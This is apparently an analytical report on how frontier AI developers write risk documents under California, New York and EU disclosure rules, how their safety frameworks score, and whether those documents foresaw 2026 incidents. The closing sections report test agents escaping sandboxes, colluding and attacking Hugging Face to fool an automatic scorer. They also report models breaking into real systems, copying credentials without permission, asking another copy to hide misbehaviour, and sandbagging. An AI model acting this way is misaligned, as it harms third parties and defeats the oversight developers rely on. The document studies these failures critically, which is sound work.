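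A developer usually publishes a model's system card when it releases the model. In the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic gives its reasons for releasing the model under its policy. OpenAI's cards condense longer internal documents, including a capability report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a safeguards report on whether the planned controls reduce the risk enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision and may accept any remaining risk.

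Anthropic's policy requires a risk report, such as the one from February 2026, every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some that it uses only internally. It must describe the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, the test results, the protections, and whether the benefits justify the risk. Expert staff draft the report and collect comments from inside and outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then approve it. If the argument rests mainly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger Anthropic adds to what would exist without it, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

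Samadi's account covers the rules as of June 2026 and describes how the companies say they work. It can't show how often a reviewer sends a draft back.

### What the law makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

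California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires such a company to publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, security, and the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. A system card can contain these summaries, so the companies could keep using that format.

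Large developers send confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the change from publication to confidential filing among several concessions to the bill's opponents. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

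SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows the framework. In another concession to opponents, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top category. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million.

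New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar duty to publish a framework, redacted if necessary. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California generally allows 15 days. New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

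The European Union's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them, including by fining a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. The EU documents are therefore written mainly for officials, who can ask the company questions, whereas Californian system cards are written for the public.

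As of December 2026, the Californian and European duties are in force and New York's are about to begin. CSIS notes that the American bills that became law were the ones closest to what companies were already doing. Developers began publishing frameworks in 2023, well before they had to, so fear of these laws can't be why they first wrote the frameworks.

### The workplace chain compared

Frontier AI has only parts of the chain through which fear of injury claims reaches British employers.

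| Link | British workplace | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Injured employee | Mostly states and campaign groups |
| Insurer | Compulsory, and often wants records | May be unable to cover the worst harms |
| Consultant | Often writes the assessment | Staff write it, with advice from lawyers and outside experts |
| Document list | 28 general entries, plus lists for each set of regulations | Ten topics that a framework must address |

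Individuals can't sue a developer for breaching SB 53's publication rules, although employees who suffer retaliation for raising concerns can sue, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The harms these documents mostly discuss, such as a biological weapon attack, have not happened, so nobody has been injured by them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. Those cases are closer to injury claims, but they concern everyday conversations with a chatbot.

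California's own suit of 16 November is closer to the subject of the risk documents. In July 2026 hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state alleges misleading statements and unsafe conduct under its Unfair Competition Law and claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance. It wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But it also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more. No court has ruled on the case.

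Insurers are the least plausible audience for these documents. In an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. If no insurer would cover such an event, none will demand a longer system card as a condition of defending the claim.

Under the list of ten topics, a developer explains how it handles each subject, whereas a claimant's solicitor using the British disclosure list asks for documents such as the cleaning rota and the accident book. Subpoenas are closer to the British list because they demand the underlying records. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes one that California served on OpenAI in October 2026, a day after reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other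 developers.

### Investors, rivals and customers

Unlike the baker, who has no shareholders, Anthropic writes its filing for investors. They may sue a company that hid a danger from them, so Anthropic has good reason to list every danger it can think of, and this kind of defensive writing errs towards too much alarm.

Other readers can turn the same warnings against the company, just as the baker's thick folder could be used against her. In November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking for court orders to change the companies' conduct. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the insurance warning, filed only days earlier, along with the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The groups'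 lawyers argue that the companies know of the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it.

Competitors also read system cards. A detailed account of a test or a failed safeguard could help them or an attacker, and SB 53 allows redactions for either reason. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

A finding that a model performs like an expert in biology or computer security worries regulators, but it also advertises the model to customers. A developer may therefore be more willing to publish alarming results about what a model can do than to admit that its controls are weak. Workplaces have no equivalent, because customers don't choose a business for its hazards.

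### Why an author might hedge or leave things out

In the comments on *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does*, a LessWrong post, one commenter argued that liability encourages silence, because any statement about catastrophic risk might later be judged misleading and a company is safer making none. Another, tlevin, replied that companies probably have to give fairly detailed information about catastrophic risk anyway, and if so, a penalty for false statements made in bad faith does more good than harm. The first commenter answered that this doesn't help with interviews and blog posts, where nothing obliges a company to speak.

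Both points seem right, but they apply to different texts. A developer can't leave its risk assessments out of a system card, because SB 53 requires a summary, but it can choose not to have its researchers speculate on a podcast. If the worry is justified, what is lost will mostly be informal candour, which is hard to measure.

An author is more likely to describe a finding vaguely in these documents than to leave it out. In an invented example, the testers' draft of a system card reads, "Two of our five novices got further with the model than without it, and we don't know why." The published version reads, "Results did not indicate significant uplift." With only five novices, the published sentence may be statistically defensible, and it would be hard to prove misleading. But a reader would worry less about the model than the testers did.

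The duty to comply with one's own framework creates a similar temptation to make vague promises. A developer that promises to test its models every two months, but takes three, has broken its framework and therefore the law. If it had promised to test "at appropriate intervals", the state would struggle to prove a violation. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what a developer discloses, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The EU's Code partly prevents this by requiring developers to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached.

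The good-faith exemption may affect a developer's internal files more than the published text. To use it, a developer has to be able to show why it believed a statement when it made it. This gives the developer a reason to keep the evidence behind each claim, which is useful if someone consults it before release. It could also encourage the kind of defendable audit trail that Power described.

### Little direct evidence of hedging

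There is little direct evidence that legal exposure has changed what developers write. The easiest evidence to find is lawyers' advice, most of which concerns deadlines. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, recommends defining terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as "discover". The definition matters because companies have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. A company that counts an incident as discovered only after an internal inquiry has more time than one that counts from the first alert. Here lawyers are shaping a record, but they aren't advising companies to tone down a risk.

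The wording of published frameworks is ambiguous evidence of whether companies write them to protect themselves. METR quotes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", a commitment the company can hardly break. But METR collected that wording before SB 53 came into force, and an author who didn't know which tests would work might have written the same. Anthropic has conceded that it has become harder to rule out some dangerous capabilities with confidence, and that its assessments can be more subjective than it would like. A company writing only to protect itself would probably have left that out.

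The most serious accusation comes from the California Attorney General, whose *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Even if true, these allegations wouldn't prove that lawyers had watered down a system card, because they concern public assurances and answers to investigators. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident.

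Staff accounts would be better evidence, and SB 53 may produce some. It protects employees responsible for managing critical risks if they report dangers or breaches, and from January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year. The Office of Emergency Services could also compare each developer's confidential summaries with its public ones. If the confidential versions were consistently franker about similar risks, that would support the suspicion of hedging, although legitimate secrets would explain some of the difference.

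### The case that disclosure laws draw out evidence

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see these laws mainly as a way to get information. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill.

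This trust in developers resembles the principle behind Britain's 1974 Act. The approach also answers part of the complaint about defensive documents, because even a document written to satisfy the law gives outsiders a claim to test, and a company that must publish its results has less freedom to say nothing. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

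Some people who worked on the Carnegie report have an interest in how people see such laws. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives the developers' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to want evidence from other sources, though they don't refute the report's argument.

How well the approach works depends on the checking, and so far most of that has come from outside SB 53. California's complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Singer and colleagues want developers to disclose this kind of evidence, but the figure emerged during an investigation with subpoenas. SB 53's ordinary reporting duty might have missed most of these cases, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes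 death or injury or fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. The Carnegie report itself says that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that would change developers' incentives. His advisers want the state to set baseline standards for all developers, expand incident reporting and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A developer would then gain less from a vague framework, since the state could judge the developer against a standard it hadn't written.

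## How specific frontier AI risk documents are

The consultant's assessment of the bakery would have fit any bakery on one floor. A reader can check an AI developer's risk document for the same fault by imagining another company's name on the cover. If a passage would still be true, it is generic, and the reader learns little from it about the developer's own models or precautions.

Some similarity between risk documents is harmless. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar "bones". All three set capability thresholds, though Google DeepMind calls them Critical Capability Levels and OpenAI sorts abilities into High and Critical. Two warehouses can likewise use the same 5 by 5 risk grid, if each manager inspects her own warehouse before filling it in.

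### Scores for twelve frameworks

By METR's count, nine of the twelve published safety frameworks cover how often the company will test its models, and eight cover when it would halt development. But a framework can cover a subject without committing the company to much. Researchers who rate AI companies' risk management assessed the same twelve companies' commitments against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

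The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers the precautions, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

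A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 10 per cent for a bare acknowledgement, 50 per cent for decent information with important gaps, and 100 per cent for an exemplary treatment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two more checked it for consistency. They wrote over 100,000 words to explain their scores for little more than 100 pages of frameworks, which lets a company dispute any particular score.

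OpenAI's score for risk identification shows how the weights work. It got 63 per cent for covering known risks (weight 40 per cent), nothing for seeking unknown ones (20 per cent) and 18 per cent for modelling how risks lead to harm (40 per cent):

0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18 ≈ 32

| Dimension | Best (%) | Worst (%) | Median (%) | Peer ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32 | Cohere, Microsoft and Naver, 7 | 16 | 47 |
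| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28 | Cohere, 5 | 17 | 39 |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41 | xAI, 5 | 21 | 54 |
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49 | Cohere, 7 | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34 | Cohere, 8 | 18 | 54 |

The peer ceiling is the score an imaginary company would get by adopting the best provision any of the twelve had published on each criterion. It is three times the median score, so most companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by borrowing from each other.

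The scores are low, but the researchers call their standard aspirational because other industries took decades to develop such practices. The scores also measure only what companies publish, so a company could score badly despite careful private procedures if its framework is short, or score well on promises it ignores. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. The researchers suggest that companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out. G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which placed third, also had help with its framework from the group that did the scoring.

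METR's count included the subject of how often to test. Anthropic scored 100 per cent on this subject because it set testing intervals both by the calendar and by the growth in computing power used for training. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90 per cent for promising to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, all among the nine companies in METR's count, scored zero. The two groups may have read different editions of the documents, but a list of the subjects a document covers is clearly a poor guide to what the company has promised to do.

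### Looking for unknown risks

A template's worst failing is that it omits hazards its author didn't think of. The researchers therefore asked whether each company had a process, before release, for finding dangers outside its existing list. To get full marks, a company had to explain why the people searching had enough time, expertise and access to the model.

Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 per cent. Amazon scored 10 per cent, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7 per cent. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process designed to find them.

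This is unlikely to be because nobody knows how to write such a promise, since OpenAI's earlier framework included a team effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Full marks on this criterion would have raised OpenAI's overall score by five points, enough to overtake Anthropic. Meta did best on searching for new threats after release, with workshops to find them and a plan to add them to its assessments. But it would add them only once a model could carry out a harmful scenario from start to finish, by which time a partial ability might already have helped someone cause harm.

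Most companies watch two to four areas of known risk. Google DeepMind was the only one to cover all four that the researchers expected: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. Few companies explained their omissions. Cohere, a Canadian developer, said it excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating models because research on those risks was still immature. That is a questionable reason to ignore a danger, but outsiders can challenge it because Cohere stated it.

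The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains a similar complaint. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. One expert criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how companies choose which risks to assess. The expert thought the prevailing focus was out of touch with real risks, including death. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they link to chatbots, but nobody has yet sued over the kind of catastrophe that frameworks mostly cover.

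The frameworks' narrow scope fits poorly with the idea that developers write them mainly from fear of legal claims. A defensive author would start with the harms that people already sue over, as the baker's consultant did when he added kettles. A simpler explanation is that the frameworks were meant to deal with catastrophic risks, although that doesn't help a reader who wants to know about all the serious risks.

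### Thresholds without numbers

No company set a limit on risk that included both the chance of harm and its severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI set a threshold for misuse of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, also without a probability, and set no limit for a loss of control over the model.

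The tests were often vague too. Eight companies scored 10 per cent or less for measurable capability thresholds, because they used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help was meaningful. None scored above 10 per cent for measurable standards of protection against misuse, such as a promise that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round a company's safeguards would succeed. Google DeepMind scored higher on security, with 50 per cent, because it tied its thresholds to security levels drawn up by RAND, a research organisation.

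The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found in 2026 that thresholds were still rarely quantitative, as in earlier editions of the Index. This agrees with the group that scored the twelve companies, but the support is weaker than it looks because the Institute took its criteria for frameworks and some of its evidence from that group. The Institute's reviewers did assign their own grades, from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which had published a framework.

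Two companies made their documents less precise while the researchers were working. One Google DeepMind threshold gave the example of AI research going twice as fast as in 2020–2024, but the next version compared the pace only with "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove why xAI dropped them. The final framework also says that xAI "may" notify law enforcement, whereas the draft promised to do so "immediately".

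Both revisions came before SB 53 took effect, so fear of breaking that law can explain them only if the companies were preparing in advance. Neither company published its reasons for the revisions. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it replaced the version that the researchers had scored. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that slowing down alone would only leave it behind. The new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause unilaterally.

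Ignorance may explain part of the vagueness. A company that adopted every company's best provisions would still score only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, and the researchers suspect that good methods for measuring these risks may not exist yet. Ignorance does not explain the low governance scores, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

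### Passages that could change hands

The passages in this table come from frameworks, which are easy to compare because they cover similar subjects. Both passages in the first pair are about security, and both in the second are about AI that speeds up AI research, so the subject can't explain the difference within each pair. Meta's passage is included because it complicates the test.

| Company | Passage | Would it fit another company? |
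|---|---|---|
| xAI | It has "implemented appropriate information security standards" | Yes, almost any |
| Amazon | Names its encryption standard and its own service for managing keys | No |
| Google DeepMind | AI is "substantially accelerating" research compared with historical rates | Yes, any developer |
| OpenAI | For several months, leaps like that from its o1 model to o3 take a fifth of the time they took in 2024 | Not without substituting other models |
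| Meta | An AI carries out a complete attack on a well-protected company network | Yes, any developer |

An auditor could check whether Amazon uses the service it names, but would struggle to show that xAI's standards were not "appropriate". People could disagree about what counts as a similar leap under OpenAI's threshold, but it specifies two models and a date that outsiders can base their arguments on.

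Meta's passage describes a hazard and is useful even though it would fit any developer, like the entry on hydrogen from forklift batteries in the Leeds template. A generic description of a company's precautions is much less useful, because readers want to know what that company does. xAI's framework contains both kinds of description. Its sentence on security could come from any developer, but it also sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. The researchers considered this the best such account in any framework.

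None of the five passages reports a finding about a model, because a framework is a policy for all of a company's models. Findings belong in system cards and risk reports. If a developer writes in one of these that it has safety-trained and evaluated its model, it could reuse the sentence for its next model. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. The model wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some runs for under $50. Another developer could not copy that into its own card without running the tests.

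### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer compare AI development to crossing a minefield in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay gives their own views, but it was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They argue that a company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it can't yet detect. They found that the frameworks did best at avoiding the detectable mines and largely neglected the undetectable ones, which is a more basic objection than vague wording.

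Much of Collman and colleagues' evidence concerns qualifiers that companies leave out. Google DeepMind, for example, described its precautions for "models that pose risks of severe harm through misuse". Collman and colleagues would insert "we assess to" before "pose", because a test can miss an ability that a later user brings out. A capable model might also deliberately perform badly in a test (known as sandbagging). A test result is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do, and they argue that companies write as if it were the maximum.

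The size of this error affects how much a reader should trust a pass. In the earlier example of probative value, an assessor passed 98 per cent of safe systems and 40 per cent of unsafe ones, so a pass raised the probability that a system was safe from 0.90 to 0.96. If she actually passed 80 per cent of the unsafe ones, a pass would raise it only to 0.92, and the chance that an approved system was unsafe would almost double, from just over 4 to just over 8 per cent. No framework that Collman and colleagues read included an estimate of how often its tests would miss a danger.

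They also found a contradiction in Anthropic's policy of March 2025. The company committed to making a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat carrying substantial risk, but it excluded highly persuasive AI on the grounds that nobody yet understood it well enough. Poor understanding of a danger might justify leaving it out of the tests, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

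Collman and colleagues want each company to publish estimates of the total risk it creates, how reliable its precautions are, how often its tests err, and how much remaining risk it will accept, with an explanation of each figure. They expect critics to attack the figures, and say this is largely why companies should publish them. They suspect that companies avoid the exercise because an honest total would frighten investors and policymakers. If so, the frameworks are defensive, but Collman and colleagues admit they can only guess how much honest mistakes, habit and motivated reasoning each contribute to the gaps.

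Numbers can be boilerplate too. The Leeds manager's likelihood of 2 came with her template, and the forecast that Boeing's battery cells would almost never vent smoke rested on a single nail test. The most valuable part of the proposal is therefore its demand for an explanation. An unexplained "1 per cent" would make readers more confident than "meaningful uplift" would, perhaps without giving them any more information.

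Collman and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but their criticism doesn't depend on that belief. Some of the criticism is out of date because it covers frameworks written between December 2023 and March 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, has since added manipulation and the internal use of models to its framework. The criticism about missing numbers has held up better.

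### Findings about particular models

For most models, outsiders have no findings to read. The Indian Express reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The firm looked for specific results about a named model, such as how often the model produced harmful output or how often attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded. It did not count general claims that a company had evaluated a model, so it was in effect applying the test for generic text.

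Only 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, had such a result. Nine had one by launch day, and the other 22 got one after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, though the companies may have tested some of them privately.

The total averages about 95 models per company, so many were probably minor versions that would get no system card anywhere. The report also gave no comparable figures for American developers, who have published cards for some of their major launches. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish an assessment based on what a model can do. Like the British employers who had no assessment from before the accident, these developers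 have too little documentation.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C+ for assessing the risks of their current models. Meta got D+, xAI got D-, and the other four companies failed. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests. Even the three highest-graded companies had not run trials on the flagship models under review to measure how much the AI helps people do harm. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and some outside testers were paid by the developer whose model they tested.

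Defenders of the leading companies can reply that a long report of one model's embarrassing failures is the opposite of boilerplate. Collman and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic published research in which one of its models worked against its operators' goals. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". That sentence would not have come from a template, and a cautious lawyer might well have cut it. The reviewers also credited Alibaba with openness about its models' tendency to misbehave.

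This reply is strong against the charge that the documents are empty. Admissions like these support it better than the Mythos results do, since a company can gain customers by reporting that its model is extraordinarily good at finding software flaws. The reply does not answer the charge that the search is too narrow. As with the Hull manager's short list, a specific entry does not prove that the author looked for other hazards. Frontier developers have published some very detailed entries, but hardly any developers promise to look for dangers beyond those already on their lists.

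## Whether AI risk documents foresaw the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. Both companies had already published documents about the dangers of their models, so readers can check whether those documents covered this kind of incident.

### What the models did

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using problems from a test called ExploitGym. It left off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Each model worked as an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents got around their isolation and began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined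 an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given problems that turned out to be unsolvable. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release, although agents running its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

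METR's account is only partly independent. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, and METR admits it was wary of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. But the investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and their findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment they were using. The models treated what they found online as part of the exercise. In the worst case, they obtained login credentials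 and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Axios did not report the target, date or cause.

### Grading the documents

A document can anticipate an accident in more or less detail. It can name the category of harm, describe the scenario, or report a test of the control. For the baker's wet steps, these would be "slips and trips", "staff carry sacks down wet stone steps", and a note that someone tried the new treads in wet shoes. The table applies these three standards to what each developer had written before its incident.

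| Incident | Named the category of harm? | Described a similar scenario? | Reported a test of the control that failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Partly | No published test known (provisional) |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Meta models hack real systems | Yes | Too little known about the incident | Too little known about the incident |

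A document deserves little credit for naming the right category of risk. Most frameworks mention hacking, but the words "cyber risk" would have given a reader no reason to look at the developer's own test machines. A list of 500 harms would almost certainly include the right category, and probably something like the right scenario, without helping anyone decide what to check first. The control test is harder to pass by writing more, because somebody has to have checked something.

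Hindsight also affects which entries people go back and check. OpenAI listed new biological weapons among its dangers, and it may have been right to do so even though no such attack has happened. The incidents are also only the ones that became public, and California's complaint mentions dozens of other losses of control at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's grades

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy in force in July, warned that a model able to get around "sandboxing or monitoring services" could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all its other risks. It also listed as a research subject a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet American and European rules, which counts evading a developer's controls as a loss of control.

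The agents' escape therefore fits a danger that OpenAI had described, but the damage fits less well. OpenAI had written about losing oversight of its models, and about attacks on military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure. The agents did get into OpenAI's own systems, but nothing in the framework's risk tables suggests that a routine test of a model's abilities could harm another company. The tables also don't cover hundreds of agents cooperating, and the closest entry is about a model colluding with the models that oversee it.

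AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out a related weakness when the framework came out. The reviewer welcomed the framework's attention to misbehaving models inside the company, but thought it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance.

Two controls failed in July, the sandbox and the monitoring. OpenAI said in August, after the attack, that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, and a heading in its technical report on the incident still called the test environment "secure". OpenAI also has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work with AI, but not on the hacking tests that went wrong.

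Most of the safeguards that OpenAI tested at length before releasing GPT-5.6 protect the public from malicious customers. After the attack, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Good results for the customers' version are therefore little evidence of how safe the stripped-down version that OpenAI was testing would be. The grade is provisional because OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report, and the full report may contain more.

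OpenAI had no reason to write a system card for the model that did most of the damage, because it never planned to release the model. Any summary of the model's risks that OpenAI filed with California would be confidential.

### Anthropic's and Meta's grades

Anthropic has tested its models' hacking ability since February 2025 and reports the results in its system cards, so it clearly recognised this category of harm. But it had apparently not considered that the test itself might hurt someone. In its explanation afterwards, it wrote that a hacking test made up of fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats.

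The test machines' isolation from the internet was the control that failed. Anthropic accepts that careful validation of every route to the internet might have prevented the incidents. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection, so no document could have contained a sound test of it. The earliest break-ins date from April. When version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 26 May, the company's records already contained unread evidence of at least one of them.

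Meta's framework included an AI attack on a company network, so Meta deserves credit for foreseeing the category of incident. Whether it also foresaw the specific scenario depends on what its models did and whether it had imagined an attacker directing them.

### A warning two weeks before the attack

OpenAI and METR reported some of the dangerous behaviour before it caused harm, which is the best argument for the documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) was public by 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. One of its most important findings was that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended. In one example, a user asked the model to keep a job running, and the model searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

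The card also includes a finding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task, the model used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

METR (2026) published its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It had detected the model cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

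Several elements of the July attack appear here: an impossible task, an outside service, and one copy of a model enlisting another. OpenAI had also run ExploitGym before. Of its 898 problems, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Someone who put these facts together could have predicted that the agents would look for help outside.

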